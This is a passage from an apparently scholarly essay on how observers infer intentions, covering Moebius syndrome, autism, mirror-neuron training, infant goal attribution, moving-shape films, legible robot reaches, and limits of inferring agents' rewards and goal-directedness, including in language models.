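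The researchers set a strict standard, counting a person as normal on a task only if they scored no lower than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average. Two of the 11 participants met this standard on all five tasks, including one of the most severely paralysed. Both could make a few tiny facial movements, but these were much the same whichever emotion they tried to imitate, and other people could not recognise the intended emotion.

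Nine failures out of 11 support the motor theory less strongly than they may seem to, because participants had to pass all five tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in five without the syndrome would fail any given task. If the tasks were also unrelated, only about a third of such people would pass all five, or between three and four in a group of 11. People who do well on one face task probably tend to do well on others, which would raise the number somewhat. So two passes are fewer than we would expect, but not dramatically fewer.

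Moebius syndrome often affects eyesight and visual perception as well as the face. Seven of the nine did at least as badly at recognising who people were, or at hearing emotion in a voice, as they did with expressions. Neither task is supposed to depend on copying a face. After accounting for performance on these other tasks, the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in the four expression tasks they could analyse this way.

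Earlier studies disagree in a similar way. Sarah Bate and colleagues reported in 2013 that five of six people with the syndrome had difficulty with at least one of three expression tests. All five also had trouble with face recognition or with more basic tests of vision and object recognition. The sixth had no such trouble and scored close to average on expressions, although he could only pucker his mouth slightly. In a larger study, 37 people with the syndrome did about as well as 37 people without it at matching photographs to the names of emotions. Critics thought an untimed task like this could miss a subtle difficulty, so Vannuscorps and colleagues made theirs harder.

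The two people who passed every test show that someone can recognise expressions normally without being able to make them. Facial movements may still help other people recognise expressions. The results also do not show that an observer can do without shared reactions altogether. The participants with Moebius syndrome could convey emotion in their speech, and nothing suggests that they were never amused or frightened. They lacked one way of showing these reactions, and had spent their lives among people who responded to the other ways.

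### Autism and misunderstanding in both directions

Researchers have also studied autistic people to learn what understanding others requires. This case is harder because autistic people differ greatly from one another, and it is unclear which reactions, if any, autistic and non-autistic people do not share. In 2006 Marco Iacoboni and Mirella Dapretto proposed what is often called the "broken mirror" hypothesis, that an impaired mirror system causes the social difficulties associated with autism.

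According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early studies suggested that mirror regions differed in autistic people, but more recent research has not consistently supported the idea. In 2007, Luigi Cattaneo and colleagues suggested that the difference might lie in chains of acts like those Fogassi had proposed for monkeys, rather than in the mirror neurons themselves. But the experiments on people cast doubt on whether mirror regions do much to identify further intentions in anyone. If they do not, a fault in them would not explain well why someone misunderstands what others are trying to achieve.

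Both proposals place the problem in the autistic observer. Damian Milton, a British sociologist who is himself autistic, argued in 2012 that it lies between the two people. He called this the double empathy problem: autistic and non-autistic people may misread each other because their experiences and ways of responding differ. An experiment that only tests how well autistic people understand non-autistic people can't show how often non-autistic people misread autistic ones.

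Milton's account predicts that two autistic people should understand each other better than a mixed pair. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested something like this in 2020 by having people pass a story along a chain, each telling it to the next. Chains of only autistic people kept about as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In 2025, however, a much larger study by Crompton and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three kinds of chain. The later result counts against the idea that mixed groups are generally worse at passing on information. But the autistic groups still did as well as the others, which is hard to explain if autistic people have a general difficulty in understanding what someone is telling them. Still, people can repeat a story accurately without knowing why the other person told it.

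Studies of movement bear more directly on intention. Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles so that one seemed, for example, to coax the other. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising what the triangles were supposed to be doing when an autistic person had moved them than when a non-autistic person had.

If autistic observers score low when judging a non-autistic person's intention from a reach for a bottle, they could be poor at using movement, or they could be used to a different way of moving. The second explanation is a serious possibility because observers find intentions easier to read in people who move as they do. To separate the two, researchers have to film reaches by both groups and show all of them to observers from both groups.

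### How mirror responses change with training

Milton's account gives experience a large role, and so does Heyes and Catmur's view that people learn their mirror responses through the kind of learning that makes a dog expect food when it hears a tin being opened. Many researchers have assumed instead that evolution produced mirror neurons because they helped animals understand one another.

Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, explain how this would work. At first, the cells that respond to the sight of a closing hand have only weak and haphazard connections to the cells that control movement. When a baby closes her hand and watches it close, both kinds of cell are active together. If they are active together often enough, and more often than either kind is active without the other, the connection between them grows stronger. Eventually, seeing someone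 else's hand close is enough to activate the cells she uses to close her own.

If mirror responses arise in this way, unusual experience should produce unusual responses. Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes tested this in 2007. They trained people to move their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move, and vice versa. When the participants later watched without moving, seeing a little finger move now activated the part of the motor cortex that controls the index finger, and seeing an index finger move activated the part that controls the little finger.

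In a later experiment, Catmur and colleagues trained one group to lift a hand when they saw a hand lifted and a foot when they saw a foot lifted. They trained another group to do the opposite. Parts of the premotor and parietal cortex that responded more to the sight of hands in the first group responded more to the sight of feet in the second. This suggests that training can reverse responses in what are usually called mirror regions.

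Gregory Hickok, a critic of mirror-neuron theories, also reasoned that people presumably did not mistake a little finger for an index finger after the finger training, so their mirror responses could not have been what told them which finger they saw. Press and colleagues question the word "presumably", since in 2010 nobody had tested whether such training affects understanding. They also argue that a learned response may still be useful. A person who sees a man raise his arm in the street might guess from an approaching taxi that he wants to hail it, then use her own learned knowledge of arm movements to check whether this movement fits. She would have to start from the taxi, because he could also be swatting a wasp.

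Hickok was probably right that a short training session would not make people unable to tell which finger was which. But telling fingers apart is very easy, and the people born without arms had trouble only with the point-light films. A better test would be to train people in the same way and then ask them to identify finger movements from a few dots.

Richard Cook and colleagues, including Heyes and Catmur, defended the view that mirror neurons come from learning. Oberman, Hubbard and McCleery (2014) objected, in *Associative learning alone is insufficient for the evolution and maintenance*, that learning is not enough to explain why people have them. In their article, Cook and colleagues had separated the origin of mirror responses from their function. Even if the responses are entirely learned, they said, we still have to find out whether they help anyone understand an action.

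On the learning account, two people share a reaction because they have similar histories. The woman at the station and the man buying his ticket may respond similarly to the sight of a hand on a screen because each has spent years watching their own hand. A person with a different history would respond differently, even if she had the same body. In this respect, a motor response would be less like a flinch than like the learned practices that Winch thought an observer of another society has to understand.

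It would also be a poor guide to whether an interpretation is correct. The people Catmur trained all came to respond in the same way to a moving little finger. If they had compared their responses, they could have concluded from their agreement only that they had been through the same experiment. For shared reactions to settle what someone intends, as the checking claim requires, we need some reason to think that the experience that produced them was a good guide to people's intentions.

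### Babies in sticky mittens

Researchers can watch experience of this kind begin in infants. In the standard test, devised by Amanda Woodward, a baby watches a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the baby loses interest. The experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds look longer when the hand reaches to the old place for the other toy than when it reaches to the new place for the same toy. They seem to have seen the earlier reaches as directed at a particular toy, not just a particular place.

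Three-month-old babies can stretch out an arm but can hardly grasp anything. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) describes an experiment in which babies of this age played in Velcro-covered mittens that made toys stick to their hands. Afterwards, they watched an experimenter wearing the same kind of mitten and expected her to keep reaching for the same toy. Babies without this practice did not expect this, and neither did babies who had only watched someone else use the mittens.

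A similar experiment taught ten-month-olds to pull a toy towards them with a cane. They later understood what someone else was using a cane to get, but babies who had only watched the training did not. These experiments are more informative than comparisons between younger and older infants. Twelve-month-olds look ahead to the container into which someone is moving a toy and six-month-olds do not, but infants change in many other ways over those six months.

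Practice can also have quite specific effects. Babies of six, eight and ten months all looked sooner towards a large ball when a hand approached it ready for a whole-hand grasp than when it approached as a fist. Only the eight- and ten-month-olds looked sooner towards a small ball when the hand was ready to pick it up between finger and thumb than when it was a fist. Babies usually learn to pick things up this way at around eight months.

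The babies in mittens may have come to understand a reach without simulating it, because they gained more than a new movement. They repeatedly saw a toy come away with a hand because of something they had done, and were probably more interested in toys and hands afterwards than babies who had only watched. Robson and Kuhlmeier point out that older infants also understand someone's goal better when they have played with that person than when they have only watched her play with someone else, so taking part seems to help even when the baby learns no new movement.

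Infants also attribute goals to moving shapes and other agents without hands, and to people whose arms bend in impossible ways, though they could not have learned these movements through practice. Victoria Southgate has suggested that infants first recognise a goal from other cues and then use their motor system to predict how the agent will reach it. Practice would improve the prediction, but infants could recognise the goal without it. Even prediction may not depend on being able to make the movement. *Typical predictive eye movements during action observation without effector-specific motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2017) reported that observers who could not have simulated an action with the same limb still looked ahead in the usual way. Babies may need practice to learn what reaching is for, but adults can learn it in other ways.

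### An observer that learned from text

Language models have never reached for anything, but they readily attribute intentions to people and to one another. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, tested four models, including GPT-4o, in a game for six players. Five players receive the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". They describe their words without lying and then vote someone out, and the spy wins by lasting until only two players remain. The most successful type of agent guessed the other players' roles and then checked its reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that tests whether conclusions follow logically. As the spy, it won an average of 17.08 per cent of games, compared with about 9.6 per cent for agents that did not try to infer roles. If everyone had voted at random without ties,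 the spy would have won about a third of the time, so the voters must have learned something from the descriptions. But the "intention" in this test is only a hidden role, and players begin the game without knowing whether they are the spy. Nobody can intend something in Anscombe's sense without knowing it, so the test provides little evidence about recognising intentions of that kind. The models are also well behind those of late 2026. Even if a newer model did much better on a fairer test, a defender of shared reactions could reply that it had learned from text by people who flinch, reach for things and recognise when others do the same. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it accepts that an observer can learn from other people's reactions without being able to have them.

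## Moving shapes and robots that seem to want something

People born without arms can recognise what others do with theirs. The reverse case is an observer with an ordinary body watching an agent that has a different kind of body, or none at all. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film, about two and a half minutes long, of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around. They cut the shapes out of cardboard and photographed them, moving them a short distance between frames. The only other thing in the film is a rectangle, the "house", with a section that opens and closes like a door.

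### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened in the film, without suggesting that the shapes were alive. Thirty-three described the actions of living things, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The remaining student wrote almost entirely in geometrical terms, but by the end she was calling the large triangle "he".

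A second group of 36 were told to treat the shapes as people, so the fact that they all did is less informative than what they agreed about. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house to hide or to get away from the fight. They agreed much less about why the triangles were fighting. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman, eleven blamed the large triangle's character, and one saw an angry mother whose children had come home late.

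Heider and Simmel traced these impressions to particular movements. The large triangle moves quickly up to the small one and stops, and the small one starts moving in the same direction at the moment of contact. This looks like a blow. When a shape and the door move together, that moment alone doesn't show which is moving the other. Everyone thought the shape was moving the door, presumably because the shapes had moved by themselves elsewhere in the film and the door never had.

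Motives depend even more on the surrounding events. "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves," Heider and Simmel wrote, since a disc that enters a house may be hiding or pursuing someone. Viewers decided that the disc was hiding because they saw a fight going on outside. When a third group of 44 watched the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied far more. In the original film, the large triangle follows the other two shapes round the house, and nearly everyone saw a chase. When the film was reversed, the two shapes followed the large triangle. Four viewers said the shapes were chasing the triangle and five said it was leading them, depending on what each viewer already thought of the characters. One of the five took the triangle for a man showing people a house he wanted to rent out.

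The study was not about whether the viewers were right, and it is not obvious what being right would mean, since the cardboard shapes wanted nothing. But Heider and Simmel arranged the shapes' movements, and their own outline of the film describes the large triangle as fighting, winning and chasing. They said they used such words only because a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow. Still, a student who wrote that the triangle chased the disc had probably understood the scene much as its makers did. She would have been wrong only if she thought the triangle itself wanted something.

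### A ball that jumps over a barrier

The students had grown up with stories about bullies and jealous lovers. Perhaps they had learned how people move when they chase or hide, and recognised the same patterns in the shapes. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, argues instead that people interpret some movements as goal-directed whatever is making them, and that they don't need much experience of human behaviour to do so. If so, young infants should attribute goals to animated shapes as readily as to people.

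In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues tested this with an animation. Infants repeatedly saw a small ball jump over a barrier and come to rest against a larger ball. Once the infants were losing interest, the researchers removed the barrier and showed the small ball either making its usual jump or going straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, whereas an infant who had noticed only how the ball moved should have found the straight path more novel and looked at it longer.

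Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, explain this by a principle of rational action, or efficiency. Under this principle, an observer takes an outcome to be the goal of an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it in the circumstances. Jumping over the barrier is the shortest available route to the larger ball, so reaching that ball can be the goal. Once the barrier is removed, the shortest route is a straight line, and the familiar jump no longer makes sense as a way to reach the ball.

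The principle also predicts when infants should not have this expectation. In a control condition, the barrier stood behind the small ball from the start, so the ball jumped over nothing. Because jumping was an inefficient way to reach the larger ball, the infants had no reason to treat reaching it as the goal. They did not show the same response to the later jump, although the test scenes were identical.

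Later experiments varied what the infants had to work out. The goal, the action and the surroundings constrain one another, so an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third.

| What infants first saw | What they could infer | What they looked at longer |
|---|---|---|
| A ball jumps over a barrier to reach another ball | Without the barrier, it should go straight | It jumps anyway |
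| A small ball goes through a narrow gap, and a large ball goes round and continues after it | The large ball is trying to catch the small one | The small ball stops and the large one travels past it |
| A ball reaches another by jumping over an area hidden by a screen | Something behind the screen is in the way | The space behind the screen is empty |

*Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), a paper from the same group, reports that nine-month-olds already responded to the first of these animations as the principle predicts, but six-month-olds did not. The effect remained when the researchers removed signs that the ball was moving by itself. Csibra adds that twelve-month-olds are more likely to attribute a goal to something that seems to start moving on its own, so self-movement helps but is not necessary.

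Infants apply the principle to people as well. In a 2002 study that Csibra describes, 14-month-olds watched a woman make an object light up by touching it with her forehead. Most infants copy this action if the person's hands are free, but only a minority did so when the woman was holding a blanket round her shoulders, perhaps because they understood that she had a reason to use her head and they had none. Efficiency can matter more to infants than a familiar kind of body. Robson and Kuhlmeier report that infants of six to eight months looked longer when an arm moved objects out of its way unnecessarily than when it snaked round an obstacle in a way no real arm could.

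The principle has a limitation. A child who hops all the way home is still going home, although hopping is not the most efficient way to get there. Adults allow for her enjoyment of hopping, but infants who applied the principle strictly would miss her goal.

The title of the 1995 paper refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Csibra and Gergely later argued that infants can predict the ball's movement without doing this. We can say that the ball wants to touch the other ball and believes the barrier is solid, but we would predict the same movement if we considered only the other ball and the barrier. Beliefs and desires become useful when the visible situation is not enough to explain an action. Csibra's example is a man who opens a bottle of wine although he doesn't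 like wine, presumably to offer it to someone else. The friend who fetched a beer for his sister is a similar case. The infant experiments didn't require this kind of inference, so they are good evidence that infants attribute goals, but they leave open whether infants think the ball intends anything.

### A hand and a rod

Amanda Woodward's work seems to point the other way. In her 1998 test with two toys, nine-month-olds expected a hand to keep reaching for the same toy but did not expect this of a rod. Robson and Kuhlmeier note that infants responded more to a change in the rod's path. Six-month-olds did not treat a mechanical claw like a hand either, even though it grasped the toy. Woodward and a colleague later found that young infants could also miss a real hand's goal when it wore a metallic glove.

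One explanation is that infants understand hands because they have hands, and the effects of practice with sticky mittens are consistent with this. But Robson and Kuhlmeier describe a later experiment in which infants of 6, 9 and 12 months watched a hand or a paper tube poke a toy from several directions. The infants then looked longer when the hand or tube approached a different toy. A paper tube resembles a hand no more than a rod does, so the varied approach presumably made the tube seem to be pursuing the toy. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, draws a compatible conclusion about human reaches that infants cannot yet make.

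Csibra doubts that Woodward's original result shows an understanding of goals even for hands, because infants might simply associate a hand with the toy it ends up holding. A later study by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville provides stronger evidence. Twelve-month-olds saw a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take the toy inside. After the toys had changed places, the infants looked longer if the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy. Infants who had seen the toys in front of the boxes instead did not show this pattern. They connected the box with getting the toy only when it had to be opened to reach the toy.

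### Watching a robot reach

If observers understand actions by reproducing them, they should find a robot arm's actions hard to understand. Tai, Scherfler and colleagues (2004) scanned people who were watching a person or a robotic arm grasp objects, and found premotor mirror activity for the person but not for the robot. They suggested that the robot's movement did not match any natural grasp represented in the observers' brains. In 2007, however, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues showed people films of an industrial robot handling objects, and found that mirror regions responded strongly to both the robot and a human hand, with no reliable difference. The regions did not respond when the robot repeated a single action, which may explain why the 2004 study found no such activity for the robot.

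According to *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, a review of such experiments, the disagreement may also come from the particular robot or from the scanning technique Tai's team used, which limits how many conditions researchers can compare. The review cites scans of awake monkeys in which a premotor area responded strongly to a robotic hand, though somewhat less than to a human one.

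Humanoid robots have produced results more like Gazzola's. *How attitudes generated by humanoid robots shape human brain activity* (2020) reports that people's brain activity was very similar whether they watched a person or a robot called iCub act gently or rudely. Jerky movements, included for comparison, also produced similar activity for the person and the robot. This overall similarity doesn't tell us whether the observers thought the robot meant to be gentle or rude. *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”* (2022) describes one difference, a stronger response in visual areas to a humanoid robot than to a person performing the same action. If these areas simply matched visual input to a template of human action, they should have responded less to the robot. The extra activity may reflect how far the robot's movements depart from normal human ones.

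A robot's appearance can also affect what observers do. Watching another person make a movement incompatible with one's own interferes with one's own movement. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* (2020) describes experiments in which a humanoid robot interfered about as much as a person did, but an industrial arm did not interfere. This need not contradict Gazzola's result, since an observer's brain can respond to a movement without disturbing what she is doing. The experiments do suggest that a machine draws more of a response from our motor systems when it looks and moves more like us. The robot has no corresponding reaction, so the two do not share the response.

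### A reach that shows its target early

People who work beside a robot need to know what it is about to pick up. Roboticists call a movement "legible" if an observer can tell its target early. In 2013 Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished legible movements from "predictable" ones, which an observer would expect if she already knew the target. Making a movement more legible can make it less predictable.

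Suppose two cups stand 10 centimetres apart and a robot's gripper starts 60 centimetres away, facing the midpoint between them. The robot is going to take the left cup. If the gripper moves in a straight line, it is only 2.5 centimetres left of centre at the halfway point. Switching to the right cup there would make the journey less than a centimetre longer than a direct reach for that cup, so an observer who expects efficient movement cannot yet rule out the right cup. If the gripper instead swings out to 10 centimetres left of centre by halfway, the detour adds nearly 2 centimetres to its journey to the left cup, but would add about 5 centimetres to a journey to the right cup. This movement is less efficient, but it lets the observer tell sooner where the robot is going, because the detour would be even less efficient as a route to the right cup.

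Making a robot move more like a person can also make its movements easier to predict. Classical robots move from point to point, while human movements have a smoother, bell-shaped course. *Perception of robotic actions and the influence of gender* cites an experiment in which people predicted the target of a movement better when the movement was human-like. This result doesn't show that exaggerated detours work, since people don't usually reach that way. Designers also imitate people to make machines more acceptable as team partners, as Kuz, Faber and colleagues describe in *Anthropomorphic Design of Human-Robot Interaction in Assembly Cells*, and a robot might achieve that without being any easier to predict.

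In a legible reach, the gripper swings left to inform the observer, though the robot could get the cup without the swing. Wittgenstein's cat isn't trying to inform anyone when it slinks through the grass, and it would do better if the bird didn't notice. The swing is therefore closer to what Anscombe meant by an expression of intention, which is separate from the attempt to carry the intention out and can therefore mislead. A designer could make the gripper swing left and then take the cup on the right. But it would be odd to say that the robot had lied, since the designer, not the robot, wanted the observer to believe something.

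### When an attribution is correct

These cases show that people can attribute goals to things with bodies quite unlike their own. The film does not refute the claim that understanding an intention requires shared reactions, because the cardboard shapes had no intentions to understand. A defender of the claim can say that the students drew on reactions they share with other people and applied them where they didn't belong. The robot with the two cups is a better counterexample, at least for goals, because it really is going to take the left cup and an observer can see this, even though the robot has never flinched or been thirsty.

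The ease with which people make an attribution is also not evidence that it is true. Thirty-three of the first 34 students saw living things in Heider and Simmel's film, and actors playing the same scenes could hardly have given that impression to many more. If people have an impression almost as often when there is no agent as when there is one, we cannot use it to tell whether an agent is present.

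An observer can learn much more about a robot or an animated shape by changing its circumstances, preferably in a way that its maker did not foresee, than by only watching. If someone slides the cup aside while the gripper is on its way, a robot that is replaying a recorded movement will close on nothing, but one that is tracking the cup will follow it. This fits Duff's view that discerning an agent's intention partly means grasping what the agent would do if things changed. Csibra suggests that infants may treat such adjustments as a sign of a goal, but the balls in his experiments only appeared to adjust. The researchers had made one animation in which the ball jumped and another in which it went straight, and infants watching a screen could not move the barrier themselves.

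The observer could still be wrong about whose goal it is. If an operator in the next room is steering the arm by remote control, the arm may follow the cup perfectly, but the goal is the operator's. She might have to find out how the arm works to discover this.

If the arm does track the cup by itself, it is fair to say that it is trying to get the cup. Whether it intends to is harder to say. It cannot answer Anscombe's question "Why?", but neither can her bird, which was still after the seed. The bird's interest in seed is connected with much else that it does, such as searching when hungry and fleeing when frightened. The arm takes cups, full or empty, because somebody set it to, so an explanation of why it took a customer's coffee has to come from the café's owner.

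## What an agent's moves in a grid can and cannot show about its goal

Many artificial agents have no body, so an observer can see only their moves. Researchers often study such agents in a grid of squares, some of them walls, where the agent can move up, down, left or right. Because researchers can calculate the best move from any square towards any goal, a grid is a good place to find out how much an agent's moves show about its goal.

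Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn a high reward, which is a score for actions or their outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. If an agent takes the shortest route to the top right corner wherever it starts, the obvious explanation is that reaching the corner earns a high reward. This explanation assumes that the agent acts efficiently, the same principle that led infants to expect a ball to go straight once the barrier had gone. But people often fail to get what they want, and repeat their mistakes. If a man keeps putting off a visit to the dentist, an observer who assumes that he is rational may have to conclude that he prefers having a toothache to going. She needs to know both what he wants and how his wants lead to actions.

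### An agent that always goes left

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's reward function and its "planner". The planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the agent's biases. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, a rule giving the agent's action in every situation. Together, p and R explain the observed policy if p(R) = π.

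In a very simple case, an agent in a corridor goes left from every square. At least three combinations of planner and reward explain its moves.

| Agent | Score for left | Score for right | How it chooses | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score | Left |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score | Left |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the scores | Left |

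Watching for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Changing the agent's circumstances, as someone might by sliding a cup away from a robot arm, would not help either, because the maximiser, the minimiser and the creature of habit would all still go left. The agent's moves do not rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that makes the agent go left.

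This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because carrying it to the left end of the corridor would be good for the maximiser, bad for the minimiser and neither for the creature of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm by "regret", the difference between the reward someone achieves and the most they could have achieved. Whatever the helper does, the regret will be at least half the greatest possible under some reward function that fits the agent's moves.

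For an agent that only ever moves along a corridor, the minimiser seems to be just the maximiser under a perverse description. It goes left whenever it can, and for Anscombe such trying is the primitive sign of wanting. Nothing obvious depends on whether we write a plus or a minus. This view is less convincing for people. A woman who turns left on her way home every evening may want to pass the bakery, may be trying to avoid it and failing, or may just have always gone that way. Most of us think only one of these is true, and a friend who wanted to help her would need to know which.

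### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If we had a true description of what the woman wants (her reward) and how she makes decisions (her planner), we could work out her policy by applying the planner to the reward. The true description therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of her policy alone.

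But we can also turn her policy into any of the three explanations in the table by adding a few lines of code. To make her a creature of habit, we add an instruction to follow the policy whatever the reward. To make her a maximiser, we score whatever she does as 1 and everything else as 0, and have her choose the highest score. To make her a minimiser, we reverse the signs and have her choose the lowest. So all three are about as short as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

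The true description is probably longer, because it has to include her biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To say what these people really wanted, we would have to say how far the digits had distorted each price. The maximiser explanation doesn't need this detail, because on that explanation every price is exactly what the person wanted to offer. Since it leaves no room for mistakes, it would also imply that Anscombe's bird wanted to land in the lime.

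Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true description is longer, citing evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and within them. Their argument about reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner in the true description of the woman gives an almost exactly as short explanation of the same behaviour, in which she wants the opposite of everything she actually wants. Someone could invent a programming language in which the true description was very short, but they would have to know that description first.

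### What an interpreter has to add

The observer therefore needs assumptions about how agents turn goals into actions, or about which goals they are likely to have. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and say that nobody can deduce them from observations alone. A common one is that an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones and makes mistakes at random. This excludes the minimiser. It works less well for the creature of habit, because an observer who relies on it will take a habit, or a repeated mistake, for a preference.

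People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions. They do not discuss Wittgenstein, but these assumptions help people interpret one another in some of the ways that shared reactions are supposed to. Suppose a cook touches a hot pan and snatches her hand away. An observer who would have done the same never considers that she was trying to burn herself and did it badly, although that explanation also fits the movement.

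The comparison fails in three ways. First, an interpreter can use an assumption without having the corresponding reaction, since an engineer could write "agents avoid damage" into a program that has no reaction to damage. Second, the argument concerns what interpreters share with one another rather than with whomever they interpret. This makes little difference when people interpret people, but a hundred people might agree that an agent in a grid wanted to reach the exit because they would all want to, and their agreement would tell us little about the agent. Third, the agent's moves can count as evidence for one goal over another only after a normative assumption has been made, whereas the explorer in the unknown country came to understand the villagers' reactions and practices together.

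### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that the agent pursues it competently, may still be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances. This is because she does not know what the agent believes about the world.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments and tries to cure as many patients as possible. In its records, treatment A works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment B for 40 per cent, and the system has learned this correctly. It now has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that fit the earlier records equally well. In one, A will work for 80 per cent of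 these patients and B for 20 per cent. In the other, A will work for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. Nobody can tell from the records which model the system relies on, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

Sometimes the observer can at least rule out a choice. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when this is possible for changes like the second drug, and ruling out a choice is easier if the new circumstances were already common in the old data. The observer can't rule out any choice if the system learns only that something has changed but not what, or if the system is pursuing a different goal and she has no idea how it relates to the one in the records.

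They also define a system as intending to be fair if its own model predicts the same benefit for a person whether or not he belongs to a certain group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with such a model, so an observer could never conclude from behaviour alone that the system intended to be unfair. This result depends on a rather demanding definition of fairness, but as with the friend who mistook gin for water, the problem arises because the observer does not know what the agent believes.

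### Measuring how far an agent pursues a goal

An observer can also start with a possible goal and ask how well the agent's behaviour fits it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In one example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The measure is how much better we can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it pursues the cheese, more or less competently, than by assuming that it moves at random. This mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum in this example. One that always goes left scores 0, because it finds the cheese only half the time.

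So the measure can distinguish a habit from the pursuit of cheese, provided the cheese isn't always in the same place. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that any agent that does worse than chance could be given a negative score, but this requires deciding in advance that getting the cheese counts as success.

The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If she measures how strongly the mouse pursues its own movements rather than the cheese, the mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score, as though its goal were to go left. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it produces would therefore be uninformative. Choosing to measure pursuit of the cheese is a normative assumption, though a very natural one.

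A low score may also mean that the agent is trying hard but lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (E[R(π)] − E[R(π₀)]) / (E[R(π\*)] − E[R(π₀)])

GD is the agent's goal-directedness. R is the total score on a task, and E means the average over many attempts. π is the agent's actual policy, π₀ is the policy of acting at random, and π\* is the best policy available to an agent with the same relevant abilities. An agent that fully uses its abilities has a GD of 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance has a GD of 0.

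In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the available blocks with an unreliable instrument. Suppose that towers built at random average 15 centimetres, that a model can measure well enough to average 18, and that its towers actually average 17. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by testing skills such as measuring separately. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most models fell short of 1 on some tasks. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The measure also leaves some of the original ambiguity because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers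 short, in which case it may have stopped measuring partly for the sake of brevity.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a system. They would prefer researchers to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The mouse example partly supports them, since the score depends on whether the researcher chooses cheese or movements. But once she chooses cheese, anyone who does the calculation will get 0.19, so the measurement is not just a matter of opinion.

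### A language model looking for the exit

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied both the moves and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. At each step, the model received a text version of a grid, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position. It reasoned in writing and then chose a move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open rooms to mazes, and the researchers told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Because they had given the model its goal, they could test how well its behaviour fitted that goal, instead of having to infer the goal from the behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

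The model made optimal moves 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. All its moves were optimal in the open rooms, but only 66.6 per cent were in the most maze-like grids. Its performance did not change reliably when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start with the goal, so its success did not depend on the direction it had to go.

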